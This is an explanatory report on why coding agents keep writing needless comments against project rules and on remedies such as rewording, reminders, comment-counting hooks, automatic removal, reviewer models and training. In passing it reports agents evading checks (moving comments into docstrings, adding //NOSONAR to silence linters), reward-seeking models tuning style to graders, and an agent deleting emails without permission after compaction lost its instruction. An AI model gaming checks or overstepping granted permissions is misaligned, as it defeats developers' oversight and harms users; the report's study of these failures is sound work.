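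*RepoST* (2025) has more direct evidence of a habit forming. It trained a model on programs written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 that had passed tests. The model then wrote more comments than it had before, and more than a version given ordinary fine-tuning, probably because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 comment more than the people who wrote the same functions. A commenting habit can therefore pass from one model to another even if nobody selects for comments. *RepoST* presents the extra comments as an advantage.

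Public code alone can't explain how much models comment. The average comment share in the single-response experiments was close to that of public Python code, though one figure counts tokens and the other characters. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini hardly comments, while its GPT-5.4-Nano comments heavily. Both presumably learned from much of the same public code, so the difference probably comes from later training or from data that OpenAI selected or generated.

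### What training rewards

Later training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), methods for generating code from a description share the goal of functional correctness. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding correctness by running the code against unit tests.

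Suppose a model writes eight answers that pass a problem's tests, four with needless comments and four without. All eight get the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the comments. If the model uses comments as working notes, its commented answers may pass more often, and the reward for passing would then strengthen the habit. This second effect is plausible, but neither the survey nor the report includes a test of it.

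Some rewards do take style into account. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) combined test results with a score from pylint, a linter for Python. Including the pylint score wouldn't necessarily reduce commenting, because pylint's default settings report functions that lack a docstring. Alibaba also trained its model on complex instructions, but only those that a program could check by running the code. A rule such as "Comment only where the reason is not obvious" would be hard to include in such training.

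There is some evidence that models adapt their style to what they expect a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models to hold different beliefs about a grader's preferences, such as which quotation marks it favors. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its reward changed its style much more than the ordinary version did. The study did not test comments.

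Companies also train models on the preferences of human raters, or of other models acting as judges. If raters liked commented code, this training would be an obvious source of the habit. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts compared pairs of Python programs, including 765 pairs that differed in how heavily they were commented. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale. Their ratings of the same commenting pair differed by 1.93 points on average, more than for complexity, modularity or readability. The paper doesn't report whether the experts leaned towards more comments or fewer, so it isn't evidence of a general preference for commented code.

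The same study found that models often choose differently between two programs than between descriptions of them. Across all four kinds of preference, GPT-5 mini's choice between two descriptions matched its choice between the corresponding programs only 25% of the time. A judge model that picks "minimal commenting" from written descriptions could therefore pick the heavily commented program, although the paper gives no separate figure for comments.

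Comments can change how a model judges code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, added the comment "correct code" to the top of programs. GPT-4o then accepted 49.0% of the wrong Python programs, up from 36.9%. Comments that described the wrong task lowered its acceptance of correct Python programs from 84.7% to 60.5%. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) found that two models trained to pick the correct program of a pair did worse when the programs included comments. The paper suggests this is because good-looking comments can make faulty code more convincing.

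These judges are old, and both studies tested whether comments mislead a judge. Neither tested whether a judge prefers more comments. There is stronger evidence for a bias towards length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how reward models favour longer answers and training then makes answers longer. Comments are an easy way to lengthen code without breaking it, but the survey's evidence is about text in general.

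### Imitation over three edits

A language model continues the text in front of it, and in a session much of that text is its own work. Suppose the context file contains the rule "no comments except where the reason is not obvious", and the agent's first edit includes one lapse:

```python
def load_notes(path):
    # Read the file
    return path.read_text()
```

For the second edit, the user asks for a way to save notes. The agent's input now contains the rule and an example that breaks it. The example has the same form as the code the agent is about to write, and the agent follows it:

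```python
def save_notes(path, text):
    # Write the file
    path.write_text(text)
```

By the third edit, there are two examples and still only one rule:

```python
def count_notes(path):
    # Count the lines
    return len(path.read_text().splitlines())
```

Each lapse makes the next more likely, even though the rule is unchanged and still present. Suppose the chance of a needless comment is 20% while the session contains none and 50% once it contains at least one. Over many sessions, 20% of first edits would contain a needless comment, as would 26% of second edits, 31% of third edits and 46% of tenth edits. The increase comes entirely from the model imitating comments already in the session. But the first comment has to come from the model's habit, so a model that rarely comments would rarely start the process.

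Outside coding, there is good evidence that models imitate their own earlier actions. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) placed agents in a maze with a few earlier moves already in their history. When those moves alternated between right and left, the agents did worse for the rest of the episode than when the moves led towards the goal. The paper concludes that agents treat their earlier actions as examples, whether or not they were good.

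In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that had decided one case correctly became more likely to break a rule on a similar case in the same session. If the same applies to comment rules, an agent that writes a useful comment about a server's 30-second limit could become more likely to write a useless one on the next function.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of imitating earlier replies from the effect of conversation length. They had GPT-5.2 continue real, ordinary chats, and a judge model flagged about 14% of its replies for wrongly carrying something over from earlier ones. In one case, the user had asked for a different method of plotting data, and the new code kept a setting that only suited the old method. The researchers took 96 flagged replies of the three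 most common kinds and replaced all earlier replies in those conversations with unrelated text of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge flagged none of the 96 new answers.

This result shows that the amount of text alone didn't produce these errors, but it is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers selected the 96 replies because something had gone wrong, so some would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway. Removing the earlier replies also left little for the model to carry over.

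*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In each conversation, the user revealed a task bit by bit, and the researchers replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". Across 264 conversations, this raised the final score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word to match the length of each original reply raised the score by 0.068, so the content of the replies had lowered the score and their length had made almost no difference.

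However, removing the earlier replies lowered scores by 0.133 on the coding tasks in the full set of conversations. An agent needs to build on its earlier code, so a harness can't simply delete that code to prevent imitation. The test measured whether the final answer was correct, not whether it followed a style rule.

### Where imitation falls short

The closest evidence on comments gives less support to the idea that models imitate the code they are shown. In Bohr's experiment, written rules reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's docstrings, but two concise example functions did not. When Peitek and colleagues had GPT-5.1 refactor files, it ended with about the same low number of inline comments whether or not the files had any at the start. In both cases, the model seems to have returned to its default despite the examples in its input.

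Xu and Wu's agents also usually followed the context file, even when every module in the project did the opposite. But the model hadn't written those modules, or Bohr's examples, earlier in the session. A model may be influenced more by its own work, and none of these three experiments tested that.

Whether a model imitates a text may depend on how the prompt presents it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) showed models examples of harmful answers. When the examples appeared as documents, the models gave no harmful answers. When the prompt also asked them to continue in the same style, 68.0% of their answers were harmful. If the same is true of code, an instruction to match the surrounding code could lead a model to imitate the existing comments. Claude Code's prompt for the Claude 5 models includes an instruction to match the surrounding code's comment density.

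Larger models may copy patterns in their prompts less often. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested two models on prompts in which every worked example had the same answer but the final question had a different one. OLMo3-7B mostly repeated the examples' answer, while the larger OLMo3-32B gave the correct answer more often.

Being larger doesn't protect a model from every kind of imitation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, in long chains of simple steps, a model makes more errors when its history already contains some. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that this effect didn't depend on model size but disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Many coding agents now reason before they edit, but in the marker experiment, Opus 4.7 had a steeper decline than the other two models even with adaptive thinking.

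### A rule's shrinking share of the context

A 15-token comment rule makes up 0.075% of a 20,000-token input, but only 0.0075% once the session has grown to 200,000 tokens. For each new token, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each earlier token gets, and a short relevant passage can get a lot. The rule's falling share of the text therefore doesn't prove that it has less effect.

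Some research supports an effect of length. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, cite earlier work in which models did worse on longer inputs even when the input contained the information they needed. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents broke rules in their system prompt more often as they took more steps. But text in the project that argued against the rule had a much more consistent effect than the number of steps.

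Other results count against length as the main cause. Li and colleagues also replaced a model's earlier replies one at a time, and the effect of each replacement barely depended on how far back the reply was. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for millions of tokens. Some runs broke down completely, but there was no clear link between the breakdowns and how full the context window was. In the marker experiment, a longer CLAUDE.md made no detectable difference, though the file was only a few thousand tokens long.

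A direct test would vary the amount of neutral text between a standing rule and the next edit and measure compliance. The neutral text should be project files and command output, since these fill most of a coding session. The filler experiments replaced only chat replies.

Work on model internals doesn't settle the matter either. Li and colleagues examined Qwen3-14B and found that replacing an influential reply changed the model's internal state more than replacing one that made no difference. But the model's attention to a reply didn't show whether it was influential, and no other internal measure worked across all three kinds of task they tested. They didn't measure attention to a standing rule.

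### Rules lost in summaries

A rule can be lost when the harness compacts the conversation history into a summary. This explanation has the firmest evidence of any but covers the fewest cases. Claude Code reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md after compaction, so compaction mostly threatens rules that a developer typed into the conversation.

Salle and colleagues measured such losses in 44 real Claude Code sessions. They used one language model to extract 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and a second to check which ones the summary kept. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about features to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Most comment rules are more like the last two groups than the first.

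The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without a comment rule, though not correctly. It can also rediscover a missing feature by reading the project's files, but it won't find a rule there that the user typed only in the conversation. If the agent has already broken the rule a few times, the files will even make comments seem welcome.

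Losses also accumulate, because each summary draws on the one before. In a second test, the first message of a programming task contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the summary instructions asked for constraints. The average also varied widely by model, from 0.51 rules left out per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the apparent accumulation may therefore come from which models wrote the later summaries.

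Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted one instruction near the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the methods they tested kept it only 17% of the time on average. That average isn't an estimate for a typical coding agent, because most of the summarising models were small or open and many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together. But in a set of real coding sessions with 126 instructions from GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6%.

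They also tested what happens after an instruction is lost. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b was told to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100, and the instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30. Losing a comment rule would do less damage, but the agent would have just as little reason to follow it.

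### Telling habit from forgetting

The explanations predict different patterns. "Forgetting" here covers both a rule that has lost influence and one that has disappeared.

| Explanation | On the first edit | Later in the session | Rules affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Violations already occur | About the same rate | Mainly against-default rules |
| Imitation | Few violations, unless existing code sets the example | More after a lapse, fewer after good examples | Any rule with examples in the session |
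| Shrinking share | Few violations | Gradual increase | Neutral rules too |
| Loss in a summary | Few violations | Sudden increase after compaction | Rules that the harness doesn't reload |

Single-response experiments show habit most clearly, because there is no long session in which a model could lose track of the rule or copy its earlier comments. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote about 187 tokens of comments per answer without a ban on comments, and still wrote about 114 with one. But the ban overrode the habit in most of the 14 models, so habit alone would not explain needless comments in their tenth edit.

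The results of Harness-IF also point to habit, since models followed rules that went against their default behavior less often than other rules. But habit can't explain why they also broke about one in six of those other rules. The models might have forgotten them, but the rules might also have been difficult to follow, or the judge model might have made mistakes.

On the dashboard task in the marker experiment, Claude Code marked almost all of the first functions in component files but few of the last ones, which doesn't fit a constant habit. Simple forgetting also fits poorly, because the login task produced about as many functions and compliance didn't decline overall. The amount of code the agent had written predicted compliance better than the number of steps did, which would be expected if its unmarked functions served as examples for later ones. But the kinds of function also changed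 during the sessions, and that could produce the same pattern.

The decline in MTAC-IFBench has the same ambiguity. Every model followed fewer rules in later turns, but most of the rules went against the models' defaults, and there was no matching set of neutral rules for comparison. Rules getting lost in summaries is unlikely to explain either decline. In the marker experiment, the rule was in CLAUDE.md throughout, and in MTAC-IFBench, models followed even the rules from the context file less often in later turns.

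The most likely explanation for needless comments is that training gives the model a habit of writing them, which produces the first one, and the agent then imitates its own code, which makes more of them likely. The evidence for the habit comes from comments themselves, including the effect of training on other models' commented code, while the evidence for imitation comes from mazes, chats and other rules. An experiment could test imitation in comments by stopping sessions after nine edits, replacing the agent's needless comments with neutral text of the same length outside the code, and comparing the tenth edit with that of an unaltered session. If the agent commented just as much in both, imitation would not be the cause of the later comments.

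## Attempts to make rules hold: wording, reminders, automatic checks and training

When an agent breaks a comment rule, the developer can reword the rule, repeat it during the session, or use a program to catch violations. The company that makes the model can also train it to follow such rules better. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, but seldom on comment rules.

### Wording

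In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rule's wording affects compliance. They took 86 tasks from ten real projects that already had a context file and added one rule as the last line of each file. The rule required the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed, much like the marker in the 1,650-session experiment.

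The rule had four versions. The direct version began "Add the comment". A second version also included the reason for the rule, that an audit system uses the marker to find functions an agent has touched. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibition began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". Each agent did every task three times with each version. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every function had the marker.

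| Style | Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | gpt-oss-120b (qwen-code) | Qwen3-Coder-Next (qwen-code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| With a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Conditional | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

This is a strict measure, since a single unmarked function fails the whole session.

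No style was best for every combination. Sonnet 5 did best with the direct rule. Adding a reason lowered its compliance by 22 points, but the same reason tripled compliance for gpt-oss-120b. Opus 5 did about equally well with both versions, and Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never followed the rule, however it was phrased. The conditional version did worse than both the direct version and the one with a reason in all three combinations where style made a significant difference.

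Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether the condition applies. This can't be the whole explanation, because the direct version also covers only functions that the agent adds or modifies. They wrote only one sentence per style, so the differences may partly reflect the exact wording. Giving Sonnet 5 a reason other than the audit system might have had a different effect.

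The prohibition is a double negative that requires a comment, so its low figures don't show that agents ignore bans on comments. For comment rules, "Do not write comments that restate the code" is probably safer than "If a comment would restate the code, leave it out". A team whose members use different agents can't count on one wording being best for every agent.

### Reminders

A reminder repeats a rule near the end of the model's input, just before the next piece of work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that tries to counter "instruction fade-out" in long sessions by inserting reminders when certain events occur. Bui presents this as a lesson from building the tool, not an experimental result.

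Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, measured the effect of reminders on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. After each tool output, their system either inserted a reminder for the model's next action or inserted none. On 200 coding tasks, reminders reduced all four kinds of error they counted, including ignoring a failed command and changing code without evidence that the change was needed. On three standard collections of real programming problems, reminders raised the average share of problems solved from 36.6% to 39.2%. However, when the system detected an error and inserted the matching reminder, the model corrected or avoided the error only 45.8% of the time.

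Those reminders addressed the mistake at hand, but a vaguer one had little effect in the tests of rules on AI contributions. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to AGENTS.md telling agents to comply with the project's AI contribution policy. The number of runs in which the agent disclosed the use of AI rose from 12 of 30 to 18 of 30 for GPT-5.5 and from 5 of 30 to 9 of 29 for GPT-5.3-Codex. It fell from 7 of 30 to 4 of 29 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and stayed at 11 of 30 for Sonnet 4.6. With so few runs, chance could explain any of these changes. Yang and colleagues conclude that a single reminder sentence, among other measures, raised compliance to between 77% and 100%, but gains of that size came mostly from telling an agent about a violation it had just committed.

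Developers can automate reminders with hooks. According to Claude Code's hooks guide, a hook can add text to every user message or reinsert text after the harness compacts the session. Reinserting text is useful for rules that a developer only typed into the conversation.

A reminder from a hook that runs just before an edit comes too late to affect that edit. When the model requests the edit, it has already written the new code, including any comments. Unless the hook also rejects the edit, the reminder can only influence the next one. A better time for the reminder is after the agent reads a file and before it writes the change.

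Repeating a comment rule is reasonable advice, since a 15-token rule repeated 40 times takes up only 600 tokens. But there is no good measurement of whether the repetition keeps an agent from commenting.

### A hook that counts comments

A program can check each edit without relying on the model to remember the rule. Suppose the rule is "no new comments", and the agent adds this function to the file that contains `retry_delay`:

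```diff
+def wait_before_retry(attempt):
+    # Get the delay
+    delay = retry_delay(attempt)
+    # Sleep for the delay
+    time.sleep(delay)
```

With a hook that runs after each edit, the correction goes like this:

1. The harness writes the edit to the file, starts the hook script and gives it the details of the edit.
2. The script compares the old and new versions of the file and finds two new comment lines.
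3. It prints an error, such as "2 new comment lines, limit 0: remove them", and ends with exit code 2. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, and in Claude Code this one means that the model should receive the error.
4. The agent edits the function again and removes both comments.
5. The hook runs on the new edit, finds no new comments and ends with exit code 0, so the agent carries on.

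The script applies the same test to every edit, so its accuracy doesn't decline over a session. But according to Claude Code's guide, a hook that runs after an edit can't undo it, so the comments stay in the file if the agent ignores the error. A hook set to run after the editing tools also misses any file that the agent changes through a shell command. The guide's solution is another hook that scans all the changed files whenever the agent finishes responding.

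When a check breaks, the agent can appear to have followed the rule. In Claude Code, a script that crashes with most exit codes lets the edit through and only shows a notice. According to its documentation, *codex-comment-checker*, a hook for Codex, produces no output if the checking program is missing.

### Why a count can't tell whether a comment is useful

The script counts comment lines, so it can enforce "no new comments" but not "only useful comments". With a limit of zero, it rejects both the useless "Sleep for the delay" and the useful "The server closes idle connections after 30 seconds". With a limit of one, it accepts either, so an agent that wrote two useless comments, "Get the delay" and "Sleep for the delay", can pass by deleting the first.

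*Comment Checker*, a similar hook, looks only for typical low-value comments such as "Initialize variables". This spares many useful comments, but patterns can't match every way of stating the obvious, so a useless comment may pass if the agent rewords it. Such tools also need exceptions for comments that a project requires. For example, *pi-comment-checker* permits the "given" and "when" labels that some teams put in their tests.

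An agent can also satisfy the count and defeat its purpose:

```python
def wait_before_retry(attempt):
    """Get the delay, then sleep for the delay."""
    delay = retry_delay(attempt)
    time.sleep(delay)
```

Python treats the docstring as a string, not a comment, so the script does not flag it. A developer can extend the check to docstrings, but the agent could then put the same explanation in a log message or a separate documentation file. The script also has to compare the comments themselves, because if it compares only the total number before and after, the agent could replace a useful comment with a useless one without changing the count.

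An agent can also get around many linters by adding a comment that switches them off. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that resolves warnings from SonarQube, a code-checking program. When the agent classifies a warning as a false alarm, it may add the comment `//NOSONAR`, which silences every warning on that line. This use is legitimate, but an agent that only has to clear the warning could hide a real problem the same way.

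An agent can do this without intending to cheat. The error message is an instruction to get the number down to zero, and moving the text into a docstring does that. How often agents respond to comment checks this way is an open question.

### How well checks work

The largest test of automatic checks, *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026), covered many kinds of project rule. It used language models to turn the rules in AGENTS.md files into 788 small checking programs. OpenCode with GPT-5.2 then worked on 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects under three conditions: with the rules in AGENTS.md alone, with the rules plus the checks, or with a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewing its changes. In the last two conditions, the agent had up to five rounds to correct its work.

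| | Rules alone | With checks | With a reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no detected violation | 67.0% | 88.3% | 50.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 422 s | 461 s |

The checks raised compliance by 21 points without reducing the number of bugs fixed, but they added about 29% to the average time. Violations of rules about commands and program structure disappeared. All the remaining violations concerned the code itself, the category that includes style.

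Some of the improvement is to be expected, because the same programs gave the agent feedback and scored the result. People reviewed 384 of the violations that the programs had found in the projects' existing code and judged 82.8% to be genuine, so some of the 21 points may come from agents changing acceptable code to satisfy a faulty check. Sharma also interpreted ambiguous rules strictly, so a rule to "keep comments short and rare" could easily become a stricter check than the developer intended.

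*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), a much smaller study, tested a writing rule that resembles a comment ban. Agents wrote cover letters under a written ban on em-dashes, with and without a linter that rejected drafts containing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used an em-dash in two of 12 drafts. The em-dash stayed in the saved letter when there was no linter, but when there was one, it rejected the draft and the agent removed the character. The newer Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used none in 12 drafts. These are single events, but they show that an automatic check can stop a violation after the model has produced it, which a written rule can't do.

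Checks also caused problems in the same project. A hook meant to block dangerous commands stopped a harmless edit because the edit's text quoted one of them. It also missed a forbidden command when the agent put an extra option in the middle. A comment script that searches for the `#` character instead of parsing the code would similarly mistake a colour code such as `"#ff0000"` for a comment.

### Removing comments afterwards

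A program can delete the comments itself instead of prompting the agent to correct its work. *silence-cli 0.8.0* does this after each edit in Claude Code, Codex and two other harnesses. If the harness reports which lines the agent added, the program removes comments only from those lines and leaves older comments in place. Otherwise, it removes comments from all uncommitted changes, which can include comments the developer has just written.

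Deleting comments automatically enforces a ban more firmly than an error message, because it works whether or not the agent follows the rule. It suits a rule that only limits comments poorly, because it would delete the note about the server's 30-second timeout along with the useless comments. By default, the program keeps documentation comments, instructions to other tools, and comments containing words such as TODO and HACK. These exceptions protect comments that projects need, but they would also keep a useless one such as "TODO: sleep for the delay".

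Removing comments afterwards could avoid some of the accuracy loss that banning them caused in single-response experiments. The model can still write comments as working notes while it composes the code, and the developer never sees them. However, *silence-cli* also notifies the model of the removal so that it stops adding comments. This saves tokens but in effect restores the ban, at least from the second edit onwards.

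Comments deleted from the file also remain in the session's history as part of the agent's original edit. If agents imitate their own earlier comments, deleting them may do little to reduce commenting during that session. It would help in the next session, which starts from the cleaned files.

### Review by a second model

A second model can judge whether a comment is useful. Claude Code supports hooks that send a question and the details of an edit to another Claude model, by default the small Haiku model, for a yes-or-no answer. An experimental version can also read the project's files, which may be needed to judge whether a comment repeats what the code already makes clear.

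ContextCov provides weak evidence that such a reviewer makes compliance worse. It reports that 50.3% of reviewed changes were free of violations, compared with 67.0% for rules alone. But its results for the reviewed changes are identical on two different measures, the automatic checks and the reviewer's own complaints. On both, 151 of 300 changes had no violations and the average was 1.01 violations per change, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

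In the study, the reviewer and the checks applied different standards. When the reviewer examined the final changes from the other two conditions, it objected to about 70% of them, including most of those made with the help of the checks. A reviewer given one narrow question, such as "Does this comment only restate the code?", might do better than one that judges a change against a whole context file. But the experts who compared commented programs often disagreed about how much commenting was right, so developers will disagree with some of the reviewer's verdicts.

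### Training

Training can change a model's habits, for example by rewarding style, while wording, reminders and checks leave them unchanged. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained its own coding model, including with extra rewards for coding style and communication. During reinforcement learning, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor monitored for such habits and added rewards to discourage unwanted ones as needed.

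This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a commenting habit. It also suggests that model makers can correct one, although the report doesn't measure how much the added rewards reduced commenting. Cursor also has internal tests of rule-following and comment quality.

Cursor also trains the model to summarise its own sessions. It gives more reward to summaries that lead to a better final result and less to those that lose critical information. This could help the model keep rules in its summaries, but only rules that affect the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on comments, the model can leave the comment rule out of a summary without losing reward.

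Rewarding compliance requires a way to measure it. *VerIF* (2025) combines code that checks exact requirements, such as length, with a reasoning model that judges matters such as style. Code could check a ban on comments, but a rule that only limits them would need the model's judgment. *VerIF* deals with written instructions in general, not with coding agents over long sessions.

Luo and colleagues come closer to the problem of long sessions. They used reminders to train a model that would later work without them. The model first learned from 8,000 successful coding sessions, then from 2,000 examples of following reminders. In the last stage, it attempted tasks without reminders. If it succeeded, training made its actions more likely. If it failed, the system wrote reminders about its mistakes and gave them to a second copy of the model, called the teacher. The teacher calculated how likely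 it would have been to choose each token at every step, and training moved the first copy towards the teacher's choices. For each token position, the penalty was

penalty = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives a possible next token, *q* is the probability that the reminded teacher gives it, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. Suppose the only choice is whether to start a comment. If the model would do so 60% of the time and the reminded teacher 5%, the penalty is 1.14. If training lowers the model's figure to 10%, the penalty falls to 0.02. The model then comments less even without a reminder.

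The training covered mistakes in solving a task, not comments. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B. The reminder tests and error counts come from 200 tasks.

| Stage of training | Reminders followed | Errors without reminders | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.8% | 446 | 36.6% |
| After coding sessions | 49.3% | 378 | 39.3% |
| After examples of reminders | 77.1% | not reported | 41.6% |
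| After the last stage | not reported | 222 | 47.9% |

Coding practice alone barely increased how often the model followed reminders, but training on 2,000 examples of following them raised the rate by 28 points. Models can therefore learn to follow instructions separately from learning to program, without getting worse at programming. The trained model still ignored nearly a quarter of the reminders. The gains in the last stage may also come partly from the extra practice, and larger models may gain less.

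For comment rules, training a model to follow instructions is more useful than training it to comment less, because the same model has to work for a team that bans comments and for another that requires a docstring in every function. Training it to comment less would help the first team but could make the second team's rule harder for the model to follow.

### Matching the remedy to the rule

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost | Comment rules it suits |
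|---|---|---|---|
| Direct wording | Nothing | Almost none | All four kinds |
| Reminders | The rule is recent in the input | A few tokens each time | All four, especially limits |
| Hook with an error message | The agent learns of each violation that the hook detects | Extra rounds and false alarms | Bans, required comments, preservation |
| Automatic removal | Comments that the program targets don't stay in the file | Loss of useful comments | Bans |
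| Second-model review | A reader other than the agent judges the change | Extra model calls and wrong verdicts | Limits |
| Training | Nothing in a single case | Only practical for model makers, with possible new habits | All four kinds |

A linter can enforce a required comment in form, but an agent can satisfy it with a false description.

A hook can help preserve existing comments by comparing the file's comments before and after an edit and flagging any that are missing. It should not require the agent to restore a missing comment, because the edit may have deleted the code it described or made it false. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before an edit can ask the user for permission instead of blocking the edit. Developers can then decide about each lost comment, but each decision interrupts their work.

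A limit such as "comment only where the reason is not obvious" is the hardest of the four to enforce. A hook can at least list the new comments at the end of each turn, so that a reviewing model or the developer can judge those instead of the whole change. If the model comments heavily, the list may be long, and a ban with occasional exceptions could take less work.

Developers should also check occasionally whether a remedy is still needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with and without their fixes, using copies of the project from the time of each failure. The 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. After switching models, a developer could test a comment rule the same way, by repeating a few old tasks without the rule and counting the comments.
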